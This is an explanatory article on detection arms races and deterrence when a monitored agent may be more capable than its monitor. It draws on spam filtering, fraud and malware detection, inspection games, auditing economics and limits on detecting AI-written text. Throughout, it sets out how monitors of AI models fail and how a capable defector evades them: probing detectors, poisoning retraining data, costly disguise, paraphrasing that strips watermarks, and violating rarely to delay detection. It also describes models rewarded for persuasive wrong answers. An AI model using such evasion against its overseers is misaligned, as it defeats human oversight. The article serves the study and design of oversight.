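# Detection arms races when the monitored agent is more capable than its monitor

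## How a detection arms race works

A detection arms race is a repeated contest between those who enforce a rule by looking for violations and those who try to break it unnoticed. Email providers filter spam, banks screen card payments for fraud, and antivirus companies scan files for malicious code. In each field, violators have learned how the checks work and changed their behaviour, and the people running the checks have had to adapt. Researchers now study the same arrangement for AI systems, where a program or a second AI model reviews what an AI model has done and flags anything that looks wrong. The monitored model may be more capable than its monitor, and it is unclear how far the experience with spam and fraud applies.

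### One round of the race

Spam went through one round of this arms race between 2005 and 2007. In June 2005 about 1% of spam carried its message in an image instead of in text. A year later the figure was 16%, according to industry statistics in Virus Bulletin's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006). Filters of the time analysed words and had become good at recognising disguised spellings, so senders put the words in images, which the filters did not read. By the start of 2007 image spam accounted for nearly 60% of junk email. Filter makers then developed ways to recognise the images, and some large businesses blocked every message with an image attached. By July the share had dropped to about 15%, as The Register's *Spammers dump images, switch to PDF files* (2007) reported, and senders were already trying PDF documents.

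Estimates of how far spammers had moved to PDFs differed widely. One security firm put PDFs at about 30% of all spam, another at 2.6%, and a third at between 2% and 7%, so the direction of the change is better established than its size. PDFs were hard to block outright because many companies required their mail systems to accept them, and a filter that blocked them all would also have blocked a lot of ordinary business mail.

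The defender's half of a round consists of retraining: collecting recent examples and fitting the filter to them again. SpamAssassin's *stats-set1*, a file of test results that comes with version 4.0.2 of that open-source spam filter, gives an idea of how much this can matter. On a collection of about 625,000 messages, the existing rules and scores missed 63.6% of the spam. New rules and scores missed 13.9% of the same spam, while the share of good mail wrongly flagged rose from 2.0% to 2.8%. (The comparison cannot separate spam that had changed to get past the old rules from spam that those rules had never covered.)

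A few terms describe such rounds in any field. A monitor is the person, program or AI model that checks whether an agent keeps a rule. Its detector is the decision rule it uses to "flag" or "pass" what it sees. A defector, such as the spammer, is an agent that breaks the rule and would gain by going unnoticed. An audit is a check of a particular case, made with some probability and usually requiring time or money. Spam filters audit every message because each check takes almost no effort, whereas a tax office has to choose which returns to examine.

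A sanction is the loss an agent suffers when the monitor flags it. A spammer loses little, because only one message goes undelivered and he can send another at once. He therefore has an almost unlimited number of tries, which is a large part of why the race over spam never ended. A defector who could lose a licence or his liberty at the first flag cannot retry as freely. The loss needed to deter him depends on how often audits take place and how often they succeed.

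### Three ways to outmatch a monitor

The capability gap is the difference in relevant skill between the monitored agent and its monitor. The agent may know more about the task, know more about the detector, or adapt faster.

People who worry about a weak monitor and a strong agent are usually worried that the agent knows more about the task. A junior auditor, for example, sees the same ledger as the accountant who wrote it but does not grasp what an entry implies. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) suggests, however, that general ability is a poor guide to how well a monitor uses the information it has. Nine language models read exchanges in which an assistant told a customer a personal detail, and judged whether the detail belonged to somebody else. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every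 such case. The models averaged 60.9%, where guessing gives 50%, and their scores showed no detectable ordering by general capability. Telling them to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

With only nine models, the experiment could reveal only a large effect. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and none were recent by late 2026. Also, no one in the experiment was trying to make the leak hard to spot. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a monitor's weakness from the capability gap alone, because some of the shortfall came from a missing instruction that is easy to add.

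Knowledge of the detector is a separate advantage that a defector can have without being especially skilled at anything else. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) divide attacks on learning detectors by how the attacker exerts influence. In an exploratory attack, he leaves the detector unchanged and learns about it, for instance by observing how it responds to cases he submits. In a causative attack, he tampers with the detector's training data so that the next version performs worse. One of their studies examined a detector of unusual network traffic that was retrained every week. Within a few weeks, aggressive contamination of the training data sharply raised the share of attacks the detector missed. Gentler contamination took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to notice.

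According to earlier research cited in *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, malware writers often test early versions of their programs on public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them. The scanners' makers may well be the better engineers, but that helps them little if malware writers can see the scanners' verdicts before releasing a program.

Which side adapts faster depends mostly on which gets feedback first. A spammer with a test account knows within minutes whether his message arrived. The monitor learns that it passed something harmful only when someone establishes the truth about that case. *ADAPT* (2025), which deals with malware classifiers, identifies this delay as a basic obstacle to keeping a detector current, and *Adapting Under Fire* (2025) points out that in network security the true label often comes from analysts after the break-in. *ADAPT*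 shortens the wait by retraining the detector on its own predictions. This suits gradual change but is weak against a defector who is already getting through, since the detector would learn from his violations as examples of honest behaviour.

The image spammers of 2007 could see which messages got through and change format within weeks, but they did not understand email better than the engineers who built the filters. A capable AI system might have both of those advantages and also understand the task better than its monitor. The historical cases provide much less evidence about that combination.

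### Two error rates and a threshold

Two numbers describe how well a detector performs. The true-positive rate, *t*, is the share of audited violations that it flags. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of audited honest cases that it flags. Most detectors score each case and flag those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more violations but also more honest cases.

jmason.ie's *On the effects of lowering your SpamAssassin threshold* (2008), a post by one of that filter's developers, gives measured values for the trade. SpamAssassin adds up points for suspicious features and by default treats a message as spam at 5.0 points.

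| Threshold (points) | Good mail flagged (*f*) | Spam missed (1 − *t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.43% | 0.26% |
| 4.0 | 0.15% | 0.91% |
| 4.5 | 0.10% | 1.13% |
| 5.0 | 0.06% | 1.49% |

Going from 5.0 to 3.0 cuts the missed spam to about a sixth and multiplies the lost good mail by seven. The developers kept the higher threshold because they regard a lost message as far worse than an unwanted one. (These figures come from a different configuration and a different period than the version 4.0.2 results above, and the two sets do not measure progress or decline.)

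A plot of *t* against *f* for every possible threshold is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the point where the detector flags nothing and both rates are 0 to the point where it flags everything and both are 1. A better detector has a higher curve between those points. Choosing a threshold only selects a point on the curve. Retraining can raise the curve, but a defector who has studied the detector lowers it again, so the monitor must accept a higher *f* to keep the same *t*.

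### Why rare violations are hard to punish

The usefulness of a flag also depends on how common violations are. Suppose a monitor audits 10,000 cases, of which 10 are violations, with *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.02. It flags 0.90 × 10 = 9 violations. It also flags 0.02 × 9,990, or about 200, honest cases. Of some 209 flags, 9 are correct, or 4.3%. In general, if π is the share of violations among all cases, Bayes' theorem gives

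$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A perfect true-positive rate would raise the 4.3% only to 4.8%. Cutting *f* to a tenth of its value, with *t* unchanged, would raise it to 31%. People tend to overlook this when they hear that a test is "90% accurate", an error called the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the calculation to computer security. He imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day, with two break-ins that touch ten records each. Even a detector that catches every intrusive record would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine. These inputs are assumptions, not measurements, but the false-positive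 rate *f* remains the limiting factor even if they change a lot. Axelsson expected a security officer who receives mostly false alarms to learn to ignore them. He mentions old security lore that the time to get past a burglar alarm is during the day, when false alarms have made the staff careless.

In the example, a monitor that sanctions everyone it flags punishes about 22 honest agents for each defector. Investigating every flag before acting requires enough staff. If the monitor has time to investigate only 50 of the 209 flags, picked at random, it will find about two of the ten violations. The effective true-positive rate then falls from 0.90 to 0.22, even though the detector hasn't changed.

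The false flags also make it hard to notice when the detector gets worse. If defectors learn enough about it to bring *t* down from 0.90 to 0.50, the monitor raises about 205 flags instead of 209. The number of false flags already varies by about 14 from one batch of 10,000 to the next by chance, so nobody watching the total would notice the drop.

### Drift and opposition

A monitor that notices its detector getting worse still has to work out why. Sometimes the cause is innocent. Customers buy different things or companies install new software, and the patterns the detector learned no longer fit. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift, and the usual remedy is to gather fresh examples and retrain. But if a defector is causing the decline, it will change its behavior in response to the retraining, which ordinary shoppers don't do.

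Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, give three marks of drift caused by an opponent: only the violating cases change, the change depends on which detector is in use because the opponent studies it before acting, and the change is always meant to make that detector fail. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, had already concluded that methods built for ordinary drift are not enough, because they let the data change over time but do not let the change be "a function of the classifier itself". They modelled detection as a game in which each side's best move depends on the other's. In their model, the defector will alter a violation only so far, because altering it has drawbacks for him. A spammer, for example, will not change his message so much that it stops selling the product.

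The first of the three marks is less clear-cut in practice. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) observes that legitimate behaviour in computer networks keeps changing while attackers change theirs, so the monitor sees both kinds of change at once. The same paper argues that a defence which waits to measure drift before reacting will always lag behind an adversary who chooses the timing.

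An arms race can also reach a point where retraining does not help. If defectors imitate honest behaviour so closely that the two overlap in everything the detector measures, more examples will not separate them, and the monitor has to measure something new. Sethi and Kantardzic think a defender should accept slightly easier evasion if that keeps evasion visible and recovery possible. Their own system reserves part of the available information for detecting attacks, and in tests it recovered quickly using true labels for fewer than 6% of cases on average. The researchers simulated the attacks in those tests, and an opponent who knew about the reserved information would be a harder test.

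Skill helps a defector understand the task, the detector and the timing, but disguise still takes effort, and he still faces the sanction if he is caught. As the capability gap grows, enforcement by audit and sanction could weaken gradually, fail suddenly, or hold. If each increment of skill lowers *t* slightly, a monitor might compensate for some time with more audits or heavier sanctions. If defectors become capable of full imitation, or if violation becomes worthwhile for many of them at once, enforcement could fail suddenly. In some tasks, checking may stay easier than cheating however capable the defector is, and there enforcement could hold. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) rated AI overseers and their opponents on the scale used for chess players, and found that extra capability favoured the overseer in some test games and the opponent in others.

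## When audits and penalties deter

We can calculate how far detection can weaken before penalties stop working. The calculation goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who proposed in 1968 to analyse crime like any other choice. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of that essay, assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects to do better from it than from using his time and resources for something else. On this view, offenders can have the same motives as other people but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

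Suppose breaking a rule brings an agent a gain *g*, the monitor audits the agent with probability *a*, and an audit always exposes a violation and leads to a sanction *F*. A violator's expected loss is then *aF*, and an agent who cares only about the average outcome complies when *aF* ≥ *g*. A 10% chance of losing 100 is just enough to cancel a gain of 10, and so is a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The probability and severity of punishment are interchangeable in this simple model because only their product matters, though Becker noted that people with judicial experience tend to think probability matters more.

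### Adding the detector's errors

Real detectors miss some violations and flag some honest agents. A violator gains *g* and expects to lose *atF*, where *t* is the true-positive rate. An honest agent forgoes the gain and still expects to lose *afF*, because the monitor sometimes punishes him by mistake. Compliance therefore pays when −*afF* ≥ *g* − *atF*, which rearranges to

$$a(t-f)F \ge g.$$

A false positive weakens deterrence as much as a missed violation does. If the monitor punishes honest agents nearly as often as violators, being honest does little to protect an agent from punishment.

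With *g* = 10 and *F* = 100, the lowest audit rate that deters is 0.10/(*t* − *f*). The last column of the table gives what an honest agent expects to lose at that audit rate if *f* is 0.05.

| *t* − *f* | Audit rate needed | Honest agent's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 12.5% | 0.63 |
| 0.40 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 0.20 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 0.10 | 100% | 5.00 |
| below 0.10 | no rate is enough | – |

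As detection weakens, the monitor can at first keep agents complying by auditing more cases. Each halving of *t* − *f* doubles the number of audits needed. When *t* − *f* falls to 0.10, which is *g*/*F*, the monitor has to audit every case. Below that point, even auditing every case fails to deter agents.

Until then, a monitor that only counts violations would see nothing wrong. The only warning would be higher spending on audits, which happens only if the monitor knows that *t* − *f* has fallen and audits more cases in response. If it keeps auditing 25% of cases, the audits stop deterring violations as soon as *t* − *f* drops below 0.40.

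Deterrence fails this abruptly only because every agent in the example has the same gain. If gains vary, a monitor that audits a quarter of cases with *F* = 100 deters agents with gains of up to 10 when *t* − *f* is 0.40, but only those with gains of up to 5 when it is 0.20. As *t* − *f* falls, violations increase gradually, starting with the agents who have the most to gain.

The condition does not depend on the share of cases that are violations. The detector in the earlier base-rate example has a *t* − *f* of 0.88, so sanctioning everyone it flags would deter very well, even though most of its flags are false. If the monitor investigates before sanctioning and lacks time for most flags, the effective rate is 0.22. When *F* is 100, that is still enough to deter a violation with a gain of 10, but not one with a gain of 30.

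*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's reasoning to language models and derives the same condition with one more factor, which accounts for the agent's mistakes. If an agent that means to comply violates by accident with probability ε, and one that means to violate complies by accident equally often, the left side is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. The agent then has less reason to try to comply, because trying makes less difference to the verdict. With ε = 0.10, a *t* − *f* of 0.40 is effectively 0.32, and the required audit rate rises from 25% to about 31%.

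The difference between how honest and violating behaviour look to the monitor limits how large *t* − *f* can be, whatever detector it uses. Where ratings like those of Engels and colleagues can be used to estimate the chance of detection from a capability gap, the condition also gives the audit rate needed for that gap.

### Why the sanction cannot simply be raised

Since the threshold is *g*/*F*, raising the sanction from 100 to 1,000 would lower it from 0.10 to 0.01, and the monitor could audit a tenth as often. This is tempting because audits cost much more than setting a higher fine. Becker cites estimates that in 1965 the United States spent about $2,000 on police and courts for each person arrested for one of seven major felonies.

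A large fine fully deters only someone who can pay it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) examined people and firms that cause accidents but cannot pay all the damages they owe, known as judgment-proof parties. They tend to take too little care, because once a judgment exceeds their assets, a bigger one takes nothing more from them. Shavell (2005) found that they also engage in the risky activity too often, and considered requiring people to hold a minimum of assets or liability insurance before they take part.

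The same limit applies to deliberate violations. An agent who owns 40 can pay a fine of at most 40. If he gains 10 from the violation, the threshold for *t* − *f* rises from 0.10 to 0.25, and when *t* − *f* is 0.40, the monitor has to audit 62.5% of cases instead of 25%. Raising the official fine from 100 to 1,000 would lower neither the threshold nor the audit rate. Firms can also lower the limit on purpose, for example by keeping their assets in separate companies or by borrowing from secured lenders, who are repaid before victims.

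Larger sanctions also fall on honest agents. At the lowest audit rate that deters, an honest agent's expected loss is *afF* = *gf*/(*t* − *f*), which does not depend on the size of the sanction. If a monitor multiplies *F* by ten and audits a tenth as often, the average loss to honest agents stays the same, but a tenth as many of them lose ten times as much. In a later lecture, Becker said that the state should consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people.

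Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, modelled a firm, such as a lender, that scores applicants who can either improve their qualifications or fake them. They assumed that doubling the penalty for faking more than doubles the harm of a false accusation. A firm that does not bear this harm prefers the largest penalty allowed and as little detection as possible, whereas a planner who counts the harm chooses a moderate penalty and more detection.

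In one version of the model, the planner's best penalty does not depend on how much an applicant gains by faking, so when that gain grows, the planner should detect more rather than punish more. This is a problem for a monitor with a weak detector, because a penalty small enough for honest agents to tolerate may be too small to deter dishonest ones. Once there are enough audits to deter faking, adding more only produces more false accusations, and at some point honest applicants stop applying.

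Agents can also spend money or effort to avoid being noticed, which economists call detection avoidance. Suppose *t* = 0.82 and *f* = 0.02, and the monitor audits 12.5% of cases with *F* = 100, just enough to deter a gain of 10. If the agent buys a disguise for 6 that lowers *t* to 0.22, his expected sanction drops from 10.25 to 2.75. Violating in disguise then leaves him 10 − 6 − 2.75 = 1.25 on average, while complying loses him 0.25, so he violates. The monitor would have to audit 20% of cases to deter him again.

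In general, a disguise that costs *x* and lowers the true-positive rate to *t′* is worth buying for a violator when *aF*(*t* − *t′*) > *x*. The left side grows with *F*, so a heavier sanction makes hiding more worthwhile. For an agent whose gain is 50 and who will violate in any case, the disguise would save 3.75 in expected fines when *F* = 50, so he does not buy it. When *F* = 100, it saves 7.50 and he does. Doubling the sanction has cut his chance of failing an audit from 82% to 22%, and his expected fines from about 5.1 to 2.75. He is still worse off overall because he has to pay for the disguise, so the heavier sanction discourages violation somewhat. But the monitor now catches only about a quarter as large a share of the violations that remain. The spending on disguise is also socially wasteful, as Becker said of the money and time that thieves put into their crimes.

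Skill lowers *x*, because a capable agent may need almost no effort to produce a disguise that would take a less capable one weeks. If the disguise is also complete, so that *t′* = *f*, the sanction no longer matters. Only *x* could then deter the agent, and it would have to be at least as large as the gain.

### When the auditor also has a choice

The discussion so far assumes that the monitor audits at whatever rate is needed. In practice, someone has to decide to carry out each audit, and that person has their own costs and incentives. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone keeps legal obligations that he has an incentive to violate (von Stengel, 2014). Applications include arms control, tax auditing, fare evasion and pollution. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field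 grew out of work on disarmament in the 1960s, and its general framework extends statistical hypothesis testing so that the inspector's error rates become part of the game.

A simple version has one agent and one auditor, each choosing without seeing what the other does. The agent gains *g* from a violation and loses *F* if an audit exposes it. The auditor pays *c* for an audit and receives a reward *b* for a catch. There are no false positives. If the agent always complied, the auditor would save money by never auditing. The agent would then violate, the auditor would start auditing, and the agent would go back to complying. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random and neither can do better by changing its strategy.

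For the auditor to be indifferent, an audit must earn exactly what it costs. If the agent violates with probability *v*, an audit brings in *vtb* on average, so *vtb* = *c*. For the agent to be indifferent, his expected sanction must equal his gain, so *atF* = *g*. This gives

$$v^* = \frac{c}{tb}, \qquad a^* = \frac{g}{tF}.$$

The violation rate depends on the auditor's costs and rewards, and the audit rate depends on the agent's. The next table uses *g* = 10, *c* = 1 and *b* = 25.

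| *t* | Violation rate | Audit rate if *F* = 100 | Audit rate if *F* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| 0.40 | 10% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.10 | 40% | 100% | 50% |

Doubling the sanction halves the number of audits and leaves the violation rate unchanged. Each audit deters the agent more, but the auditor carries out fewer, and the two changes cancel out. Weaker detection raises the violation rate, because an auditor who catches fewer of the violations he examines needs more violations for auditing to be worthwhile. This rise begins as soon as detection weakens, whereas in the earlier calculation a weakening detector only cost more money until it reached a threshold.

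Here too, deterrence fails when *t* is below a threshold. If *tF* is less than *g*, the agent violates even if he expects an audit every time. If *tb* is less than *c*, an audit is never worth its cost, so the auditor doesn't audit and the agent violates. With *F* = 100, violations jump from 40% to 100% as *t* falls below 0.10.

The result that penalties do not reduce violations holds only if the auditor is free to cut back on audits as soon as violations become rare, and if both sides know each other's payoffs or learn them by trial and error. A tax office with a fixed number of inspectors and no other work for them would not cut back, at least not quickly.

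Agarwal and colleagues give these roles to two language models, a "solver" that answers a question and an "auditor" that decides whether to have the answer checked. The solver's gain comes from its training. If human raters reward plausible answers, a persuasive wrong answer may score higher than an honest admission of doubt. The researchers use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, without assuming that the model thinks about rewards.

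In their basic version, a check always reaches the right verdict, but the auditor pays an extra charge *k* when it has called for a check on a correct answer. The equilibrium rates of violating and auditing are

$$v^* = \frac{c+k}{b+k}, \qquad a^* = \frac{g}{F},$$

where *F* is the difference between the solver's reward for passing and its reward for failing. The penalty is again absent from the violation rate. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 25, the solver violates 4% of the time if *k* is zero and 17% of the time if *k* is 4. Charging an auditor for false alarms is an obvious way to protect honest agents, but it also makes the auditor reluctant to look.

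Agarwal and colleagues then allow the check to be wrong, and find that a large enough reward for catches can produce full compliance. The auditor receives *b* for every verdict against the solver, including false ones. If *k* is zero and *fb* exceeds *c*, false verdicts alone cover the cost of auditing. The auditor then checks everything, and the solver always complies if *t* − *f* is above its threshold. The researchers consider this undesirable because so much checking may be expensive. Another drawback is that, since the solver always complies, every sanction falls on a solver that was trying to comply.

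Models in training adjust a little at a time, and these adjustments do not reliably lead to the calculated equilibrium rates. The researchers therefore propose changing the rewards during training to keep the pair close to full compliance with little auditing, and they tried this on programming tasks.

### Committing to an audit rate

An auditor who can commit to an audit rate in advance does much better. Suppose that, with *t* = 0.80 and *F* = 100, he announces that he will audit slightly more than 12.5% of cases and has no way to back out. The agent then complies every time. In the inspection game with the same numbers, the auditor audited 12.5% of cases, but the agent violated in 5% of them. The violations disappear because the agent knows that the auditor will not audit less when he finds nothing.

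A promise to continue auditing is hard to keep, because audits that deter every violation find none and so appear to be a waste of money. If the auditor's superiors judge him by how many violations he catches, they will eventually cut his budget. A fixed quota, a published rule or a random draw that the auditor does not control can remove the temptation to audit less.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest a random draw of this kind for AI systems. A judge, such as a human or a more reliable procedure, reviews every answer that the auditor flags and a random share ρ of the rest. Neither model knows in advance which answers will be drawn. Even an auditor that never raised a flag could not hide the solver's errors completely. But the random review deters on its own only if ρ(*t* − *f*)*F* ≥ *g*. With *t* − *f* = 0.80, *F* = 100 and a gain *g* of 10, reviewing 5% of answers at random would be too little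 and 12.5% would be just enough.

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) assume that the auditor commits to a policy first and that the agents then settle on the equilibrium worst for the auditor. One of their motivating examples is a US benefit programme that pays only people who report less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency cannot verify every report, so it must decide which kinds to audit and how often.

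Their worked example has two equally common types of applicant, entitled to payments of 1 and 2. A low-type applicant who claims to be high-type receives 2 and loses 4 if the agency audits him. His expected payoff from lying is therefore 2 − 4*p*, where *p* is the share of high claims that the agency audits, and he would get 1 by telling the truth. Every low-type applicant lies when *p* is below a quarter, and everyone tells the truth when it is above. The agency's payoff per applicant jumps from 0.25 to nearly 1.88 as *p* crosses that point.

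At an audit rate of exactly a quarter, the applicants are indifferent between lying and telling the truth and might all lie, so the agency has to audit slightly more than that. No policy is exactly optimal in this example, because the agency could always lower any rate above a quarter a little further and still deter lying. Das and colleagues give a method that gets as close to the optimum as one likes, in a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of applicant types.

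In their model, raising penalties or making audits cheaper never hurts the auditor. If the penalty doubles, he can audit half as often, get the same behaviour and keep the savings. In the inspection game he would also audit less, but violations would continue. A fixed audit budget produces another abrupt failure. If the agency in the example can afford at most one audit for every four applicants, it is an equilibrium under any policy for everybody to claim the larger payment. Looking at the overall pattern of claims before deciding whom to audit does not help either, provided that penalties do not grow proportionally faster than payments.

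This model assumes that audits never make mistakes. If they caught only half of the false claims, the turning point in the example would rise from a quarter to a half. If they caught fewer than a quarter, no audit rate would make people honest.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also let the auditor commit, and they study agents with several ways to cheat. In their example, an applicant can qualify honestly for a loan by earning a credential, which costs him 0.6. He could instead fake his asset statement at a cost of 0.2 or his income at a cost of 0.3. If the lender catches him, he ends up 2 worse off than if the fake had succeeded. Checks that catch 20% of false asset statements are just enough to deter that fake, but if the lender checks nothing else, the applicant fakes his income. To make him earn the credential, the lender must also catch 15% of false income claims.

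An auditor therefore gains nothing from covering one route unless he also covers the others available to the same agent. When agents have different but overlapping sets of routes and the number of inspections is capped, finding the best allocation is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. This difficulty disappears if the auditor's only aim is deterrence and he can buy any number of inspections at a fixed price each. A more capable agent probably has more routes, including some that the auditor has not thought of and does not check.

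Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also show that some cheating can remain under the best policy. If agents differ in how much they would lose when caught, a uniform audit rate deters those with the most to lose. Deterring the rest may take more audits than their cheating justifies, so finding some violations does not necessarily mean the audit rate is too low.

### Firms that complied anyway

American firms generally complied with environmental rules in the late 1970s and early 1980s, even though regulators seldom inspected them and rarely punished the violations they found. The expected fine was low compared with the cost of complying. Their compliance seemed to contradict Becker's condition, which predicts widespread violation where audits are rare and fines are small. Winston Harrington described the pattern in 1988, and economists call it the Harrington paradox.

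Harrington's own explanation was that regulators concentrate inspections on firms that are more likely to be in violation, so a firm with a bad record can expect much closer attention. Suppose a firm gains 10 from a violation, the fine is 20, and there is a 10% chance of an inspection that would expose it. The expected fine is 2, far less than the gain. But if getting caught also brings years of frequent inspections that cost the firm another 80, the real sanction is 100 and the expected loss is 10. On this account, Becker's condition holds, and the official fine is only a small part of *F*.

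Another explanation is that regulators treat firms leniently if they report their own violations. Some managers may also care about the environment or about how they see themselves, and would comply without inspections. In that case the condition describes only the agents who need deterring.

Little data exists to decide between these explanations, or even to confirm the paradox. In 2001, Norway's pollution agency found no serious violations among the firms it studied, but it found minor deviations in 80% of them. Norwegian penalties were light for minor violations and very strict for serious ones, so the firms behaved much as Becker would expect.

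A capable defector would weaken some of these mechanisms more than others. Targeted inspection depends on catching a violator at least once, since the regulator uses his record to decide where to look. Leniency gives an agent a reason to confess only if staying quiet is risky. Both therefore become less effective as *t* approaches *f*. An agent who complies out of conviction will do so even if the detector is weak, but the monitor would then find it hard to distinguish him from an agent whose violations it misses.

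## The most any detector can see

The deterrence condition depends on the detector only through *t* − *f*. A better detector makes that difference larger, but the evidence limits how large it can get. If honest and dishonest agents look much the same to the monitor, even a perfect reasoner will confuse them.

### Total variation distance

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two probability distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a monitor reviews expense claims and sees only the kind of receipt attached to each.

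| What the monitor sees | Honest claims | False claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full receipt | 70% | 40% | −30 points |
| Partial receipt | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| No receipt | 10% | 30% | +20 points |

TV is half the sum of the absolute differences: ½(0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20) = 0.30. It is 0 when honest and false claims produce identical evidence, and 1 when no observation could come from both.

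A detector in this example is a list of observations to flag. Flagging only missing receipts gives *t* = 0.30 and *f* = 0.10, a difference of 0.20. Adding partial receipts gives *t* = 0.60 and *f* = 0.30, a difference of 0.30. Adding full receipts flags everything, so the difference falls to 0. No list does better than 0.30, which is the total variation distance (TV).

The same holds for any detector. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of observation *x* from an honest agent and *Q*(*x*) its probability from a violator. If the detector flags the observations in a set *A*, then

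$$t-f=\sum_{x\in A}\bigl[Q(x)-P(x)\bigr]\;\le\sum_{x:\,Q(x)>P(x)}\bigl[Q(x)-P(x)\bigr]=\mathrm{TV}.$$

The inequality holds because a detector maximizes *t* − *f* by flagging every observation with a positive difference and no others. The final step follows because both distributions add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences have totals of equal size, each half the sum of the absolute differences. A detector that sometimes decides at random cannot exceed the limit either, because its *t* − *f* is an average over detectors that never do.

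Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations flagged and the share of honest cases passed, or ½(*t* + 1 − *f*). It therefore cannot exceed ½ + TV/2, which is 65% for the expense claims, compared with 50% for guessing.

This proof does not depend on the monitor's skill. Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that a better algorithm can approach the limit but cannot recover information that the observation does not contain. A monitor that also phoned the restaurant would have a different observation, and its TV might be close to 1.

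A monitor deters most when it audits every case with the best possible detector, so the condition *a*(*t* − *f*)*F* ≥ *g* can hold only if TV is at least *g*/*F*. With a gain of 10 and a sanction of 100, a TV of 0.30 is enough if the monitor audits at least a third of the claims. If the employee could pay only 30, TV would have to be at least 0.33, so with a TV of 0.30 no detector or audit rate would deter him.

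The detector with the largest *t* − *f* can penalize honest people heavily. With a sanction of 100, flagging both partial and missing receipts deters false claims at an audit rate of 33%, but an honest employee then expects to lose 10, as much as a false claim earns. Flagging only missing receipts halves that loss but requires auditing 50% of claims. If the monitor tolerates a false-positive rate of only 1%, it can catch at most 31% of the false claims, because *t* cannot exceed *f* + TV.

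### The argument over AI-written text

Researchers who try to detect AI-written text have argued about TV in exactly these terms. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned the limit into one on the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le\tfrac12+\mathrm{TV}-\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2.$$

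If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A detector can catch 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones only if the TV is at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues argued that more advanced language models imitate human writing more closely, so TV shrinks and reliable detection becomes harder. They acknowledged that this premise is hard to check, because there are too many possible texts to estimate TV from samples. They tested it in two simplified settings. In one, small neural networks learned artificial sequences of three symbols, and larger networks came closer to the true distribution. In the other, they compared the four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, after sorting its vocabulary into five groups. TV was again lower for larger models. But grouping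 words can hide differences between texts and cannot create them, so the full TV may have fallen less, or not at all.

A developer can also keep TV high by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing by another model cut the detection rate for one watermark from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied a month later in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They accepted the limit but pointed out that it applies to a single observation, and a monitor often has many. For example, someone who wants to know whether a social media account is a bot can read all its posts.

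### How evidence accumulates

Suppose a sign appears in 50% of honest cases and 60% of violations, so the total variation distance (TV) for one case is 0.10. The monitor watches the same agent in many independent cases and counts how often the sign appears.

| Cases observed | Largest possible *t* − *f* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 25 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.69 |
| 400 | 0.96 |

Over 100 cases, an honest agent shows the sign about 50 times, give or take 5, and an agent that violates every time shows it about 60 times. The difference between the expected counts grows in proportion to the number of cases, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number.

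Chakraborty and colleagues prove that total variation distance (TV) approaches 1 exponentially fast as independent observations accumulate, unless the two distributions are identical. If TV for one observation is δ, reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² observations. Fewer are enough if violations sometimes leave a mark that honest behaviour never leaves. If a tenth of violations leave such a mark, δ is again 0.10, but ten observations bring TV to 0.65.

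In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. Each observation adds less information when it depends on the others, so the monitor then needs more of them.

A defector can delay detection by violating rarely. If he violates in only one case out of ten, δ falls from 0.10 to 0.01, and the monitor needs about a hundred times as many cases to detect him. By then he has committed about ten times as many violations as he would have by violating in every case.

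An agent's gains accumulate along with the evidence against him, so better evidence does not automatically restore deterrence. An agent who gains 10 from each of 100 violations earns 1,000. If he faces a single sanction of 100, even certain detection would not deter him. The total variation distance over *n* cases is at most *n* times the distance for one, so a fixed sanction at the end cannot deter repeated violations if it would not deter a single one. The sanction has to grow with the number of violations, for instance by taking back everything the agent has earned.

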